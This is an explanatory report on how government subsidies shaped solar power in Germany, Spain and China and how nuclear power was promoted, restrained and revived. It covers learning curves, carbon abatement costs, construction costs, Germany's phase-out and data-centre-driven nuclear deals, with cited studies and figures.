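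1. The local grid operator had to connect anyone who put up panels, and had to buy all the electricity they fed in.
2. It paid the rate in force when the panels went up, and kept paying it for twenty years.
3. The grid companies sold the electricity on the wholesale market for much less than they had paid.
4. They recovered the difference through a surcharge on electricity bills.
5. Each year the rate for new installations fell by a set percentage, so owners had a reason not to wait and manufacturers had to cut costs to keep selling.

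For example, a household that put 4 kilowatts of panels on its roof in 2006 paid about €20,000. The panels produced perhaps 3,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At the top rate of 51.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the household received about €1,865 a year, recovered its outlay in eleven years, and had nine more years of guaranteed income. The same electricity was worth about €170 a year on the wholesale market. Other electricity customers paid the remaining €1,700 or so.

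Households took almost no risk, so banks lent to them freely. The rates and totals below come from *The Cost of Abating CO2 Emissions by Renewable Energy Incentives in Germany* (Marcantonini and Ellerman, 2013).

| Year | Top rate for new panels (euro cents per kWh) | New capacity (megawatts) | Payments to all solar owners (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50.6 | 44 | – |
| 2003 | 45.7 | 139 | 0.15 |
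| 2004 | 57.4 | 670 | 0.28 |
| 2006 | 51.8 | 843 | 1.18 |
| 2008 | 46.8 | 1,950 | 2.22 |
| 2010 | 39.1 | 7,406 | 5.09 |

The jump in 2004 followed a revision of the law that raised the rate for small roofs by a quarter, partly to replace a programme of cheap loans. New installations grew nearly fivefold within a year. It is hard to think of another cause that would have had such a large effect in Germany that year. Total capacity rose from 76 megawatts in 2000 to over 17,000 megawatts in 2010. In 2010, German solar owners received more than €5 billion for about 2 percent of the country's electricity.

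All customers paid the surcharge, apart from heavy industry, which was largely exempt. Tenants therefore helped pay for panels on homeowners' roofs. The surcharge, which covered all renewable sources, rose from about 2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 to almost 7 cents in 2017. Since July 2022 taxpayers have covered the cost instead.

For some years the subsidies did not make panels cheaper. Until the mid-2000s solar manufacturers had relied largely on wafers that the chip industry rejected. German demand helped to use up that supply, and between 2005 and 2008 the price of purified silicon rose sharply, peaking at more than $400 a kilogram. Module prices stayed near $4 a watt, so part of what German households paid became profit for silicon producers. High silicon prices also encouraged those producers to build new plants, which opened just as the next boom ended.

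### Boom and bust in Spain

A feed-in tariff fixes the price paid for solar power but not how much capacity gets built. If panels get cheaper faster than the tariff falls, profits rise and developers rush to build. In 2007 Spain, which gets far more sun than Germany, offered up to 44 cents a kilowatt-hour. The government had planned for about 0.4 GW by 2010. Developers hurried to connect before the rate expired in September 2008, and installed about 2.6 GW that year, more than was installed in any other country.

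The Spanish government responded with a limit of 500 megawatts a year and lower rates, and in 2009 new installations fell below 100 megawatts. Spain had also kept household electricity prices below the cost of supply, so the subsidies added to a debt that the power companies carried for their customers. By 2013 that debt exceeded €25 billion, although solar was only one of its causes. The government then replaced the promised rates with what it considered a reasonable return, including for plants already built, and foreign investors filed dozens of arbitration claims.

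The collapse of Spain's solar market and the financial crisis left the world's manufacturers with too many modules just as the new silicon plants opened. By 2010 a module sold for around $2 a watt, half its price two years earlier.

### China: factories first, customers later

Many of the modules on German and Spanish roofs came from China, where people bought hardly any. *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, attributes the industry's rise almost entirely to local governments, at least at first. Officials whose careers depended on local growth competed to attract factories with cheap land, loans, tax breaks and cash. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found many kinds of subsidies. Hefei, for example, offered 12 percent of the cost of a new production line, and Guilin paid 10,000 yuan to any company whose research centre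 won provincial certification. Chinese output grew by 76 percent a year between 2004 and 2013.

European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, and China's solar industry lost its customers. To save the industry, China's central government created a market at home, with a national feed-in tariff from 2011. China had under 1 GW of panels at the end of 2010, but by 2015 it had more than Germany. From 2015 the central government tried, with limited success, to withdraw the subsidies. In 2023 China installed 217 GW, about as much as the rest of the world.

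### The learning curve and what it costs to climb down

Since the 1970s, module costs have fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. Engineers describe the pattern with a learning curve:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative output ÷ initial output)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−*b*). For a learning rate of 20 percent, 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* ≈ 0.322.

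Suppose solar costs $4 a watt when the world has made 1 GW of panels, and a rival source of power provides the same service for $1 a watt. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts solar's price by 20%, solar costs $3.20 at 2 GW, $2.56 at 4 GW and $2.05 at 8 GW. It reaches $1 at about 74 GW, when (cumulative output in GW)^(−0.322) = ¼. By then buyers have spent about $103 billion on the 73 GW added since the start. The rival would have cost them $73 billion, so the extra cost of making solar competitive is about $30 billion. If solar's price keeps falling at the same rate, buyers recover that sum through cheaper panels by about 230 GW, ignoring interest.

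This looks like a good investment for the world as a whole, but no manufacturer would make it alone. Suppose ten companies sell panels and all learn from whatever the industry does. If one company bears the $30 billion, its cost falls to $1, but so do the costs of its nine competitors, who spent nothing. They then undercut any price that would let it recover its money. A company might take the risk if it could keep its knowledge to itself, but solar manufacturers could not. Equipment suppliers sold whole production lines to anyone who could pay, and the founder of Suntech, one of the first big Chinese manufacturers, had learned his trade at an Australian university.

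The learning is thus an external benefit. Countries face a similar problem, because German customers could not keep cheap panels for Germany.

The extra cost depends heavily on the learning rate. If the rate were 10 percent instead of 20, solar would not match the price of its competitor until about 9,100 GW had been installed, and the extra cost would be around $1.6 trillion. Some technologies, including nuclear power, have at times become more expensive with experience. A government that bought solar in 2000 had three decades of data showing that costs fell, but it was still betting that they would keep following the curve.

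### Whether output causes the fall

The formula describes a correlation, but a government that subsidises output to lower costs is relying on higher output to cause the fall. Suppose cumulative output doubles every three years while advances in other industries cut the cost of panels by 7 percent a year. After three years the cost is 0.93³ ≈ 0.80 of what it was. The data would fit a 20 percent learning rate, even though doubling output overnight would not lower the price. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more panels when they become cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus objected in 2014 that a learning curve cannot separate progress caused by sales from progress that would have happened anyway, and Gerarden (2022) accepts this in *Demanding Innovation*.

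Kavlak and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using engineering relationships to write an equation for a module's cost. In it, the cost per watt is the sum of silicon, other materials and factory costs, divided by the module's output and by the share of products good enough to sell. They then filled in the values for three different years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt (2015 dollars) | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |
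| Share of sunlight converted | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Silicon price per kilogram (2015 dollars) | 126 | 36 | 26 |
| Thickness of the silicon (thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Typical factory output (megawatts a year) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Share of products good enough to sell | 75% | 86% | 95% |

The effects of the changes multiply, so thinner silicon saves less money once silicon is cheap. Kavlak and colleagues use logarithms to divide the fall in cost among the changes. For 1980 to 2001, they use an intermediate cost of about $12.30 a watt. The share of sunlight that panels converted to electricity rose from 8 to 13 percent, which accounts for 12.30 × ln(13 ÷ 8), or about $6, of the $25 fall in cost per watt. That is 24 percent of the total.

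No single change accounts for most of the fall over the whole period. Better conversion of sunlight contributed 23 percent, cheaper materials other than silicon 21, cheaper silicon 16, and using less silicon 14. Larger wafers and larger factories contributed 11 percent each, and fewer rejects 7. After 2001, larger factories contributed the most, at 36 percent.

In 2006, the energy policy scholar Gregory Nemet attributed nearly half of the fall in panel costs up to 2001 to bigger factories, whereas Kavlak and colleagues later attributed only 8 percent to them for 1980 to 2001. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions. Nemet let every cost fall as factories grew and left out materials other than silicon, while Kavlak and colleagues let only labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment costs fall with size. Both studies attribute little of the fall to learning by doing in the narrow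 sense of small improvements that workers make through repetition. The name "learning curve" is therefore misleading, since most of the savings came from laboratory research and from scale.

Kavlak and colleagues also examine what drove the technical changes, attributing 59 percent of the fall in cost to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. They estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, were responsible for about 60 percent of the fall. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* reported the same figure and attributed another 30 percent to government-funded research.

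The 60 percent figure adds together the effects of scale (22), learning by doing (7) and half of all research (29.5). It is weaker than it looks because it assumes that companies paid for half the research and that subsidised markets prompted all three contributions. Oil companies and calculator makers also bought panels. If private research had no effect on cost, the figure drops to about a third. It also does not apply to Germany in particular. Of the $28 fall in cost, $25 came before 2001, as did most of the fall that the study attributes to market policy. The German tariff had hardly begun by then, and public research played a larger role in those years.

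It partly answers the sceptic. Kavlak and colleagues put the contribution from outside the solar industry, mostly from chip making, at 23 percent at most. Nobody would build a factory that makes 1,000 megawatts a year for customers who buy 13. It is difficult to see how costs could have fallen so far after 2001, when scale mattered most, without a mass market, and at $4 a watt only subsidies could create one.

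### How many panels the subsidies sold

Gerarden estimated what would have happened without subsidies. He modelled fifteen companies that made about 70 percent of the world's conventional panels, and their sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world between 2010 and 2015. Subsidies in these markets rose and fell at different times, so he could estimate how buyers responded. Sales in Japan were low until the government introduced a feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and fell when it cut the rate in 2015. Sales in Germany fell after a subsidy cut in 2012, even though panels were getting cheaper.

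Ending subsidies would have reduced the solar capacity installed worldwide in those six years by 51 percent if only buyers had reacted. But manufacturers, expecting fewer sales, would also have spent less on making panels convert more sunlight, and costs would have stayed higher. With that effect included, installations would have been 78 percent lower.

Germany's subsidies also prompted innovation that led to extra panel sales, 86 percent of them outside Germany. This figure measures the spillover described in the learning-curve argument, but between countries instead of companies.

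The 51 percent figure is based on observed behaviour and agrees with studies of smaller markets, but the 78 percent figure also depends on a model of how companies decide to invest. Gerarden finds that better conversion of sunlight explains between 3 and 32 percent of the fall in production costs, so the size of the innovation effect is quite uncertain.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues ask a similar question about China, where 43 of 358 cities had introduced a solar subsidy by 2020. They compare each of these cities with a weighted average of cities that never subsidised solar, chosen to match its path before the subsidy. Patents rose by 64 percent in the subsidised cities, and output, exports and the number of companies also rose sharply. Subsidies to factories and research helped local industry much more than subsidies to buyers, as one would expect, since households can buy panels made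 in other cities.

Because a city might gain simply by taking business from its neighbours, the study also models the whole Chinese economy. In that model, the cities' policies account for about half of the fall in solar prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, not counting any benefits to the climate. Research subsidies are the best value in the model, but no city offered them without factory subsidies, so that ranking depends on the model rather than on any city's experience.

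Half for Chinese cities and 60 percent for market policies worldwide already add up to more than 100 percent, because each study estimates the effect of removing one set of policies while leaving the others in place. Chinese factories needed German customers, who got cheap panels after 2010 because Chinese cities had subsidised the factories. Without either, solar would probably have remained a product for satellites and remote places for much longer, though none of these studies estimates how many years.

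China's surge in production may also have held back innovation. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that subsidised Chinese output lowered prices but undermined promising alternatives to the standard silicon panel. The American company Solyndra, which made thin-film tubes with a federal loan guarantee of $535 million, went bankrupt in 2011 as silicon panels became cheaper. This is Arthur's lock-in, with Chinese city governments helping the winning design. It is compatible with the rise in patents, since a country can patent a great deal while improving a single design. As with the Dvorak keyboard, it is hard to establish whether the lost alternatives would have been better, and silicon panels at $0.25 a watt would be very hard to beat.

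### The cost per tonne of carbon

As a way to cut emissions at home, Germany's solar subsidy was very expensive. For 2010, Marcantonini and Ellerman took the payments to solar owners, spread over the life of the panels (€4.50 billion), and subtracted the fuel (€0.42 billion) and carbon permits (€0.11 billion) that power stations no longer needed. They divided the rest by roughly 7.3 million tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide, which gives €547 a tonne. The average for 2006 to 2010 was €537. Wind power cost about €44 a tonne by the same method, and a European carbon permit averaged under €11.

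Kosch, Rausch and Abrell (2019), in *Carbon abatement with renewables*, used changes in the weather to see which power stations cut back when the sun shone or the wind blew. They put the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide in Germany and Spain at €411 to €1,944 for solar and €82 to €276 for wind. The true cost may be higher, because European law caps the total emissions of power stations and factories. When German solar displaced coal, it freed permits that other plants could use.

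Both studies leave out the effect on the future price of panels. Marcantonini and Ellerman explain that they could not credit one country with learning that is "notoriously international". But that learning is the only good argument for what Germany did, and a rough calculation shows how its value could compare with the cost. At the 2010 rate, twenty years of payments for the panels already in place come to about €100 billion, and the electricity itself was worth perhaps a tenth of that. The world installed about 655 GW in 2025. If Germany's early purchases made those panels just 10 cents a watt cheaper than they would otherwise have been, buyers saved around $65 billion that year, mostly outside Germany.

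So the policy was probably good value for the world but not for the people who paid for it. It could also have cost less. Manufacturers learn as much from making a panel for Andalusia as from making one for Hamburg, but the panel generates far more electricity in Andalusia. Germany also kept its subsidy rates high while silicon was scarce, when extra demand mainly raised prices.

### Solar in 2025 and 2026

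BloombergNEF, an energy research company, estimates that the world added 655 GW of solar capacity in 2025. The International Energy Agency's count is 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The same article reports that solar now supplies over 8 percent of the world's electricity. Total capacity has passed 3,000 GW, forty times the capacity solar needed to match its rival in the worked example.

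Solar installations are falling in 2026. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, 15 percent less than in 2025, as Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reported on 1 December. Analysts had underestimated solar for nearly two decades, but this time BloombergNEF lowered its forecast, which had been 649 GW in August.

All of the fall is in China, where BloombergNEF expects installations to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW. Its figures imply that installations in the rest of the world will rise from 272 GW to 313 GW. In June 2025 China stopped paying fixed prices for electricity from new solar plants, and their owners now compete in auctions and sell on the open market. The midday price of electricity has collapsed in provinces with many solar panels, because the panels all produce at the same hours. State-owned developers usually want a return of at least 6.5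 percent, and they are postponing projects that no longer offer it.

Subsidies therefore still mattered in the largest market long after panels had become cheap. But the obstacle has changed. A panel at $0.25 a watt is worth little to its owner if it produces electricity when nobody needs more, and batteries and power lines help with that more than cheaper panels would. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, likewise finds that the bottleneck is moving from the cost of panels to fitting solar into the grid.

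Manufacturers are in trouble as well. The world's factories, most of them Chinese, can make over 1,000 GW of modules a year, far more than customers are buying. The trade site PV Tech reports that a price war has made production unprofitable for many leading companies, and that the Chinese industry association is trying to end it. Shareholders and Chinese local governments are therefore funding some of the recent fall in prices, which could reverse even with no loss of manufacturing know-how.

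The United States has moved furthest away from subsidising buyers. For most of the past two decades, a federal tax credit refunded 30 percent of the cost of a solar installation. A law President Trump signed in July 2025 ended the credit for homeowners who bought panels after that year. Commercial projects qualify only if they started construction by 4 July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027.

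American buyers also pay more for the panels themselves. Joule Post reports that the median module price rose 35 percent between July and October 2026, to $0.385 a watt, about three times the European price. A minimum import price of $0.38 a watt and a 15 percent tariff apply from 4 December 2026. The government wants to revive domestic production. The American share of the world's capacity to make purified silicon fell from 50 percent in 2005 to under 2 percent in 2024, according to White House figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Unveils 15% Tariff on Key Material for Solar Panels and Microchips* (2026).

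Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reported that the research company GlobalData lists American policy among the reasons for the worldwide fall in 2026, along with changes in China and Pakistan. Households felt the loss of the credit at once, but most of the effect on large projects is still to come. Developers had a strong incentive to start work before the July deadline, as Spanish developers did in 2008, and those who did generally have about four years to finish. It will not be clear until after that how much solar power Americans will build now that their government has raised its price.

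## Nuclear power: promoted, held back and promoted again

Governments paid to develop nuclear power long before they subsidised solar panels, and many later turned against it. A reactor splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. Reactors supplied about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s but only 9 percent in 2025. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy closed its last one in 1990 and Germany in 2023, although all three countries had access to the same technology.

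### How governments created the industry

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with other countries for peaceful uses, and the next year Congress let American companies own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, had to both promote civilian reactors and regulate their safety. The navy's submarine programme supplied the basic design for the first full-scale American plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Insurers would not cover a major accident, so that year Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million and promised to pay most of it.

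Power companies still hesitated until 1963, when General Electric and then Westinghouse began selling complete plants at a fixed price. The manufacturers lost money on these plants but won customers. American power companies ordered about forty reactors in 1973 alone.

After the 1973 oil embargo, the French government announced the Messmer Plan, named after the prime minister, to produce most of the country's electricity from nuclear reactors. It did so without a public or parliamentary debate, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power in four countries.

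### American costs before and after Three Mile Island

Engineers compare plants by their overnight cost, the cost of construction without interest, as if the plant were built in one night. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used this measure for 107 American plants and found a learning rate of −115 percent, meaning that each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity multiplied the cost by about 2.15. Each doubling of solar output cut the cost of a module by about 20 percent. Because an average might hide savings within a single design, they also examined the four standard designs that Americans built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

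In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, although little radiation escaped. The industry was already in trouble. Power companies had ordered only two reactors in 1978, and they eventually cancelled nearly every order they had placed after 1973. Electricity use was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. After the accident, productivity on nuclear building sites fell abruptly. The next American reactors to be started and finished were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began in 2013.

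Delay is expensive because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. Suppose a plant costs $6 billion before interest, and the owner borrows the money at 8 percent and spends it evenly over the construction period. By opening day the plant has cost about $7.3 billion if construction took five years and $9.9 billion if it took twelve. Regulators, protesters and late suppliers can all raise the cost by delaying the work.

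### Regulation, protest and plain cost

Many people blame regulation for the rising cost of building American reactors. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It considers rule changes during construction especially damaging because builders had to redo finished work.

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse reactor design into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices and site supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. An official American account from 1988 attributed the rise in these indirect costs partly to a growing number of safety rules, but also to rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale.

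To examine the causes more closely, they modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. The cost of each cubic metre is the price of the material plus the cost of labour, which is the hourly wage divided by the volume a worker installs in an hour. As an invented example, suppose concrete costs $150 a cubic metre and a worker earns $50 an hour and installs a fifth of a cubic metre an hour. The total is $400 (150 + 50 ÷ 0.2). If productivity halves, the total rises to $650, even with the same design and wage.

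Something like this happened between 1976 and 1987, when productivity fell by 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. In one survey from the period, workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because another crew was in the way. Most of the increase in the building's cost came after 1987, with a new Westinghouse design that has a steel shell five times as thick and relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency.

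Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the containment building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors who interfered with the work. They attribute another 30 percent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to worsening performance on site. Regulation's share is probably higher than 30 percent, because safety was one aim of the redesigns and the study counts as research some quality checks that regulators demanded. The result may not hold for a whole plant, since direct work on the containment building made up only 3 to 4 percent of plant costs in 1976 and 1987.

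Protests succeeded most clearly against individual projects. Local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, as others later did at Wyhl. American campaigners never won a national ban, but they helped create the political pressure for stricter rules. Large protests in France achieved much less, because the national government was committed to nuclear power and a state company built the plants. Italians voted on the matter directly in 1987, a year after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and between 70 and 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions.

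Cost would have limited American nuclear power even with looser rules. AI Impacts starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) for electricity from a new American plant, including $120 for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much. At Korean prices, construction would come to $30 and the total to $60, compared with $40 to $70 for gas and $70 to $160 for coal. Cheaper reactors could have replaced a lot of coal, but they would have had no clear advantage over gas once the shale boom made gas cheap. Even some American plants that were already built closed early because gas and wind power cost less.

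The United States stopped building new reactors mainly because they cost too much, and regulation was one of several reasons for the cost. In Italy and Germany, voters and politicians closed plants that still worked.

### Why experience helped some countries and not others

Costs rose much more slowly in France than in the United States. The French national audit office found that construction cost about €1,070 a kilowatt at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, and €2,060 at Chooz, which opened in 2000, both in 2010 euros. The later Civaux plant cost €1,370. In South Korea, costs did not rise over the long run, according to the figures AI Impacts uses.

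France and South Korea each had one dominant state-owned power company that repeatedly ordered a few standard designs, so crews and suppliers could move from one reactor to the next. In the United States, dozens of power companies hired different designers and builders, and plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything else. Earlier research cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs in France fell when the same company repeated the same model and rose with new designs. Costs stayed stable between 1980 and 2011 in Japan, where national policy was supportive.

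The advantage disappears when construction stops. After a long gap, France began building a reactor of a new design at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid only in December 2024, twelve years late. At Vogtle and an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. China, which builds reactors continuously, connected one in 2025 after 62 months of construction.

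This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Few independent auditors have checked Asian construction costs, and South Korea's nuclear industry had a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013. Repetition also cannot cut the cost of reactors as it did for solar panels. A factory can make millions of identical panels and change the design every few months, but a reactor takes years to build, mostly outdoors, and each site is different.

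### Fukushima and the German exit

Germany did not start building any new reactors after 1982. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party that had grown partly out of the protests at Wyhl. The new government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power over about two decades. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, while the evacuation killed many more. About 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power in the following weeks. Merkel took eight older reactors offline almost immediately and restored the 2022 deadline for the rest. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the German government let the last three reactors run a few months past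 the deadline, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 changed opinion in Germany, although the German reactors were the same as before and cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run. Opponents there already had a party and a phase-out plan that the government could bring back. France, which had an anti-nuclear Green party but no agreed phase-out plan, kept its reactors. Japan shut down all of its reactors but has since restarted some.

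### The death toll from using other fuels

Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity, gas about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, according to Our World in Data figures used by AI Impacts. Most deaths from coal and gas result from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from accidents, and most of the deaths it counts resulted from the Fukushima evacuation. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear.

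AI Impacts multiplies these rates by 800 terawatt-hours, a fifth of American electricity, and concludes that replacing that much coal power with nuclear would prevent 20,000 deaths a year. That is probably too high for the United States. The estimate cited earlier, of 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010, works out at about 7 deaths per terawatt-hour. At that rate, the switch would prevent around 6,000 deaths a year. AI Impacts also assumes that every new reactor would have replaced coal.

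Germany offers better evidence because it closed working plants on a known date. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened otherwise:

1. They gathered data for 2010 to 2017 on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output, much of it hour by hour.
2. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions.
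3. They ran the model once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running, which left less demand for other plants to meet.
4. They converted the difference in each plant's output into fuel burned, pollution, deaths and money.

Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of it, net imports 10.2 and gas plants 8.3. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent. The extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. These deaths accounted for over 70 percent of the total cost of about $12 billion.

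Jarvis and colleagues lowered that estimate to €3 to €8 billion a year in the final version, published in 2022 with data up to 2019. The death toll is also uncertain. When they used readings from air pollution monitors near the plants, the working paper's estimate of the damage from deaths fell by half, which implies roughly 540 deaths a year. Even with these lower figures, the phase-out was very costly for a policy meant to protect people.

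### The case for closing reactors

Supporters of the phase-out reply that these studies undervalue accidents and waste. The working paper values both at about $3 per megawatt-hour, or $0.2 billion a year, and raising that tenfold adds less than $2 billion to the phase-out's benefits. Still, some risks are hard to price. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and economists normally discount future harm. At 3 percent a year, $1 billion of damage three centuries from now counts as about $140,000 today. Someone who thinks future people's safety matters as much as our own has good reason to reject that figure.

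Accident risk is easier to check. A disaster like Fukushima might cost $750 billion, by the highest estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite. At $12 billion a year over 21 years, the phase-out would be worth its cost only if it prevented a one-in-three chance of such a disaster. At the published range of costs, that chance would need to be roughly 10 to 25 percent. Jarvis and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50 percent chance of an accident this serious every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors, so its own risk over 21 years was about 1 percent at most. An accident in a crowded country could cost more than Fukushima, but it would have to cost about ten times more to change the result.

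Cheaper renewables are a much stronger argument against building new reactors than against running existing ones. *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026), an anti-nuclear campaigner's summary of an annual survey of the industry, reports that nuclear capacity grew by only 1.5 GW in 2025, compared with 159 GW for wind and several hundred for solar. A reactor produces far more electricity per gigawatt of capacity than a solar panel, but solar and wind together generated twice as much as nuclear that year. Reactors connected to the grid between 2023 and 2025 took almost eleven years to build on average. Money spent on panels therefore cuts emissions sooner, although panels need batteries or other plants as backup.

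Germany's reactors already existed, however, and its new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. German coal generation fell by more than a quarter in 2023, the year the last reactors closed, as supporters of the phase-out point out, but it would probably have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open. The phase-out may also have encouraged investment in renewables, since the government raised its 2020 target for renewables' share of electricity from 30 to 35 percent. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this in the working paper, their estimate of the phase-out's annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

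The phase-out remained popular, with 81 percent support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident but can rarely link a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

### Whether substitutes made restraint easy

Barnett and colleagues reject nuclear power as evidence that societies can control technology. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do nearly the same job for nearly the same price.

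The nuclear closures affected German electricity buyers much as this argument predicts, raising wholesale prices by only about 4 percent and leaving the supply reliable. Most of the harm fell on people who breathed the smoke from the coal burned instead. Coal was a close substitute for nuclear power only from the buyer's point of view, and giving up nuclear power was easy partly because the price of electricity didn't reflect the deaths from that smoke.

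The pattern across countries gives the argument some support. France and South Korea had little fuel of their own, and both built many reactors. The United States and Germany had plenty of coal. But Italy also imported most of its fuel and still gave up nuclear power. Japan gave it up too for several years after Fukushima, although the substitutes were expensive. According to research that Jarvis and colleagues cite, higher electricity prices led Japanese households to use less energy, and more people died in very cold weather. Germany closed its last reactors soon after losing most of its Russian gas.

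Substitutes therefore made restraint easier, but they did not determine which countries would choose it. How quickly policy changed once electricity became scarce is better evidence for determinism. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because they have no substitute.

### The revival: what is built and what is promised

At the UN climate conference in 2023, more than twenty countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 have now signed. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) lists several reversals. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and the lower house of Italy's parliament passed an enabling law for nuclear power in June 2026. Estonia, which has no reactors, passed its first nuclear law the same month. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025 and has already taken steps towards a possible return, according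 to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

A new law does not quickly undo the effects of an old one. Belgium still closed three reactors in 2025 because years of planning for closure had left too little time to prepare them to run longer.

In the United States much of the new demand comes from data centres for AI. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reported in October that the government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called Crane. All three closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive. No commercial reactor is known to have restarted after its owner began to decommission it. Edwin Lyman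 of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that the owners are not spending enough to protect these old plants from more extreme weather.

Microsoft has agreed to buy Crane's electricity for twenty years, starting in late 2027, and Google will buy electricity from Duane Arnold starting in 2029. Meta has announced agreements for up to 6.6 GW by 2035, and Amazon has agreed to buy 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The companies have not disclosed the prices. Susquehanna and several of the plants supplying Meta are already running, so those contracts mostly redirect existing electricity, though they may keep plants open or pay for upgrades.

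Much of the promised new capacity depends on small modular reactors, which factories would make in sections. Amazon wants 5 GW of them by 2039, and Google wants 0.5 GW by 2035. According to Green, no reactor made on a factory line exists yet. The anti-nuclear group WISE International (2025) calls the plan incoherent because data centres need power much sooner than small reactors can supply it.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Those standards assume that even a tiny dose does some harm, which critics of regulation say leads to endless spending on trivial risks. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend the existing approach and warn against weakening safety rules for the sake of an AI race. Faster decisions should reduce delays before construction, but judging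 by the productivity figures, they probably will not make American reactors cheap.

The world's reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, calculates that capacity would reach 1,457 GW by 2050 if every government met its target:

| Source of capacity in 2050 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
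| Reactors already operating | 401 |
| Under construction | 82 |
| Planned | 114 |
| Proposed or possible | 302 |
| Needed to meet targets, with no project yet | 559 |

Companies are building about 8 percent of the new nuclear capacity that governments want, and more than half of that capacity is not part of any project. To meet the governments' goals, companies would have to start construction about six times as often by the mid-2030s. The forecast also assumes that many reactors will run for up to eighty years.

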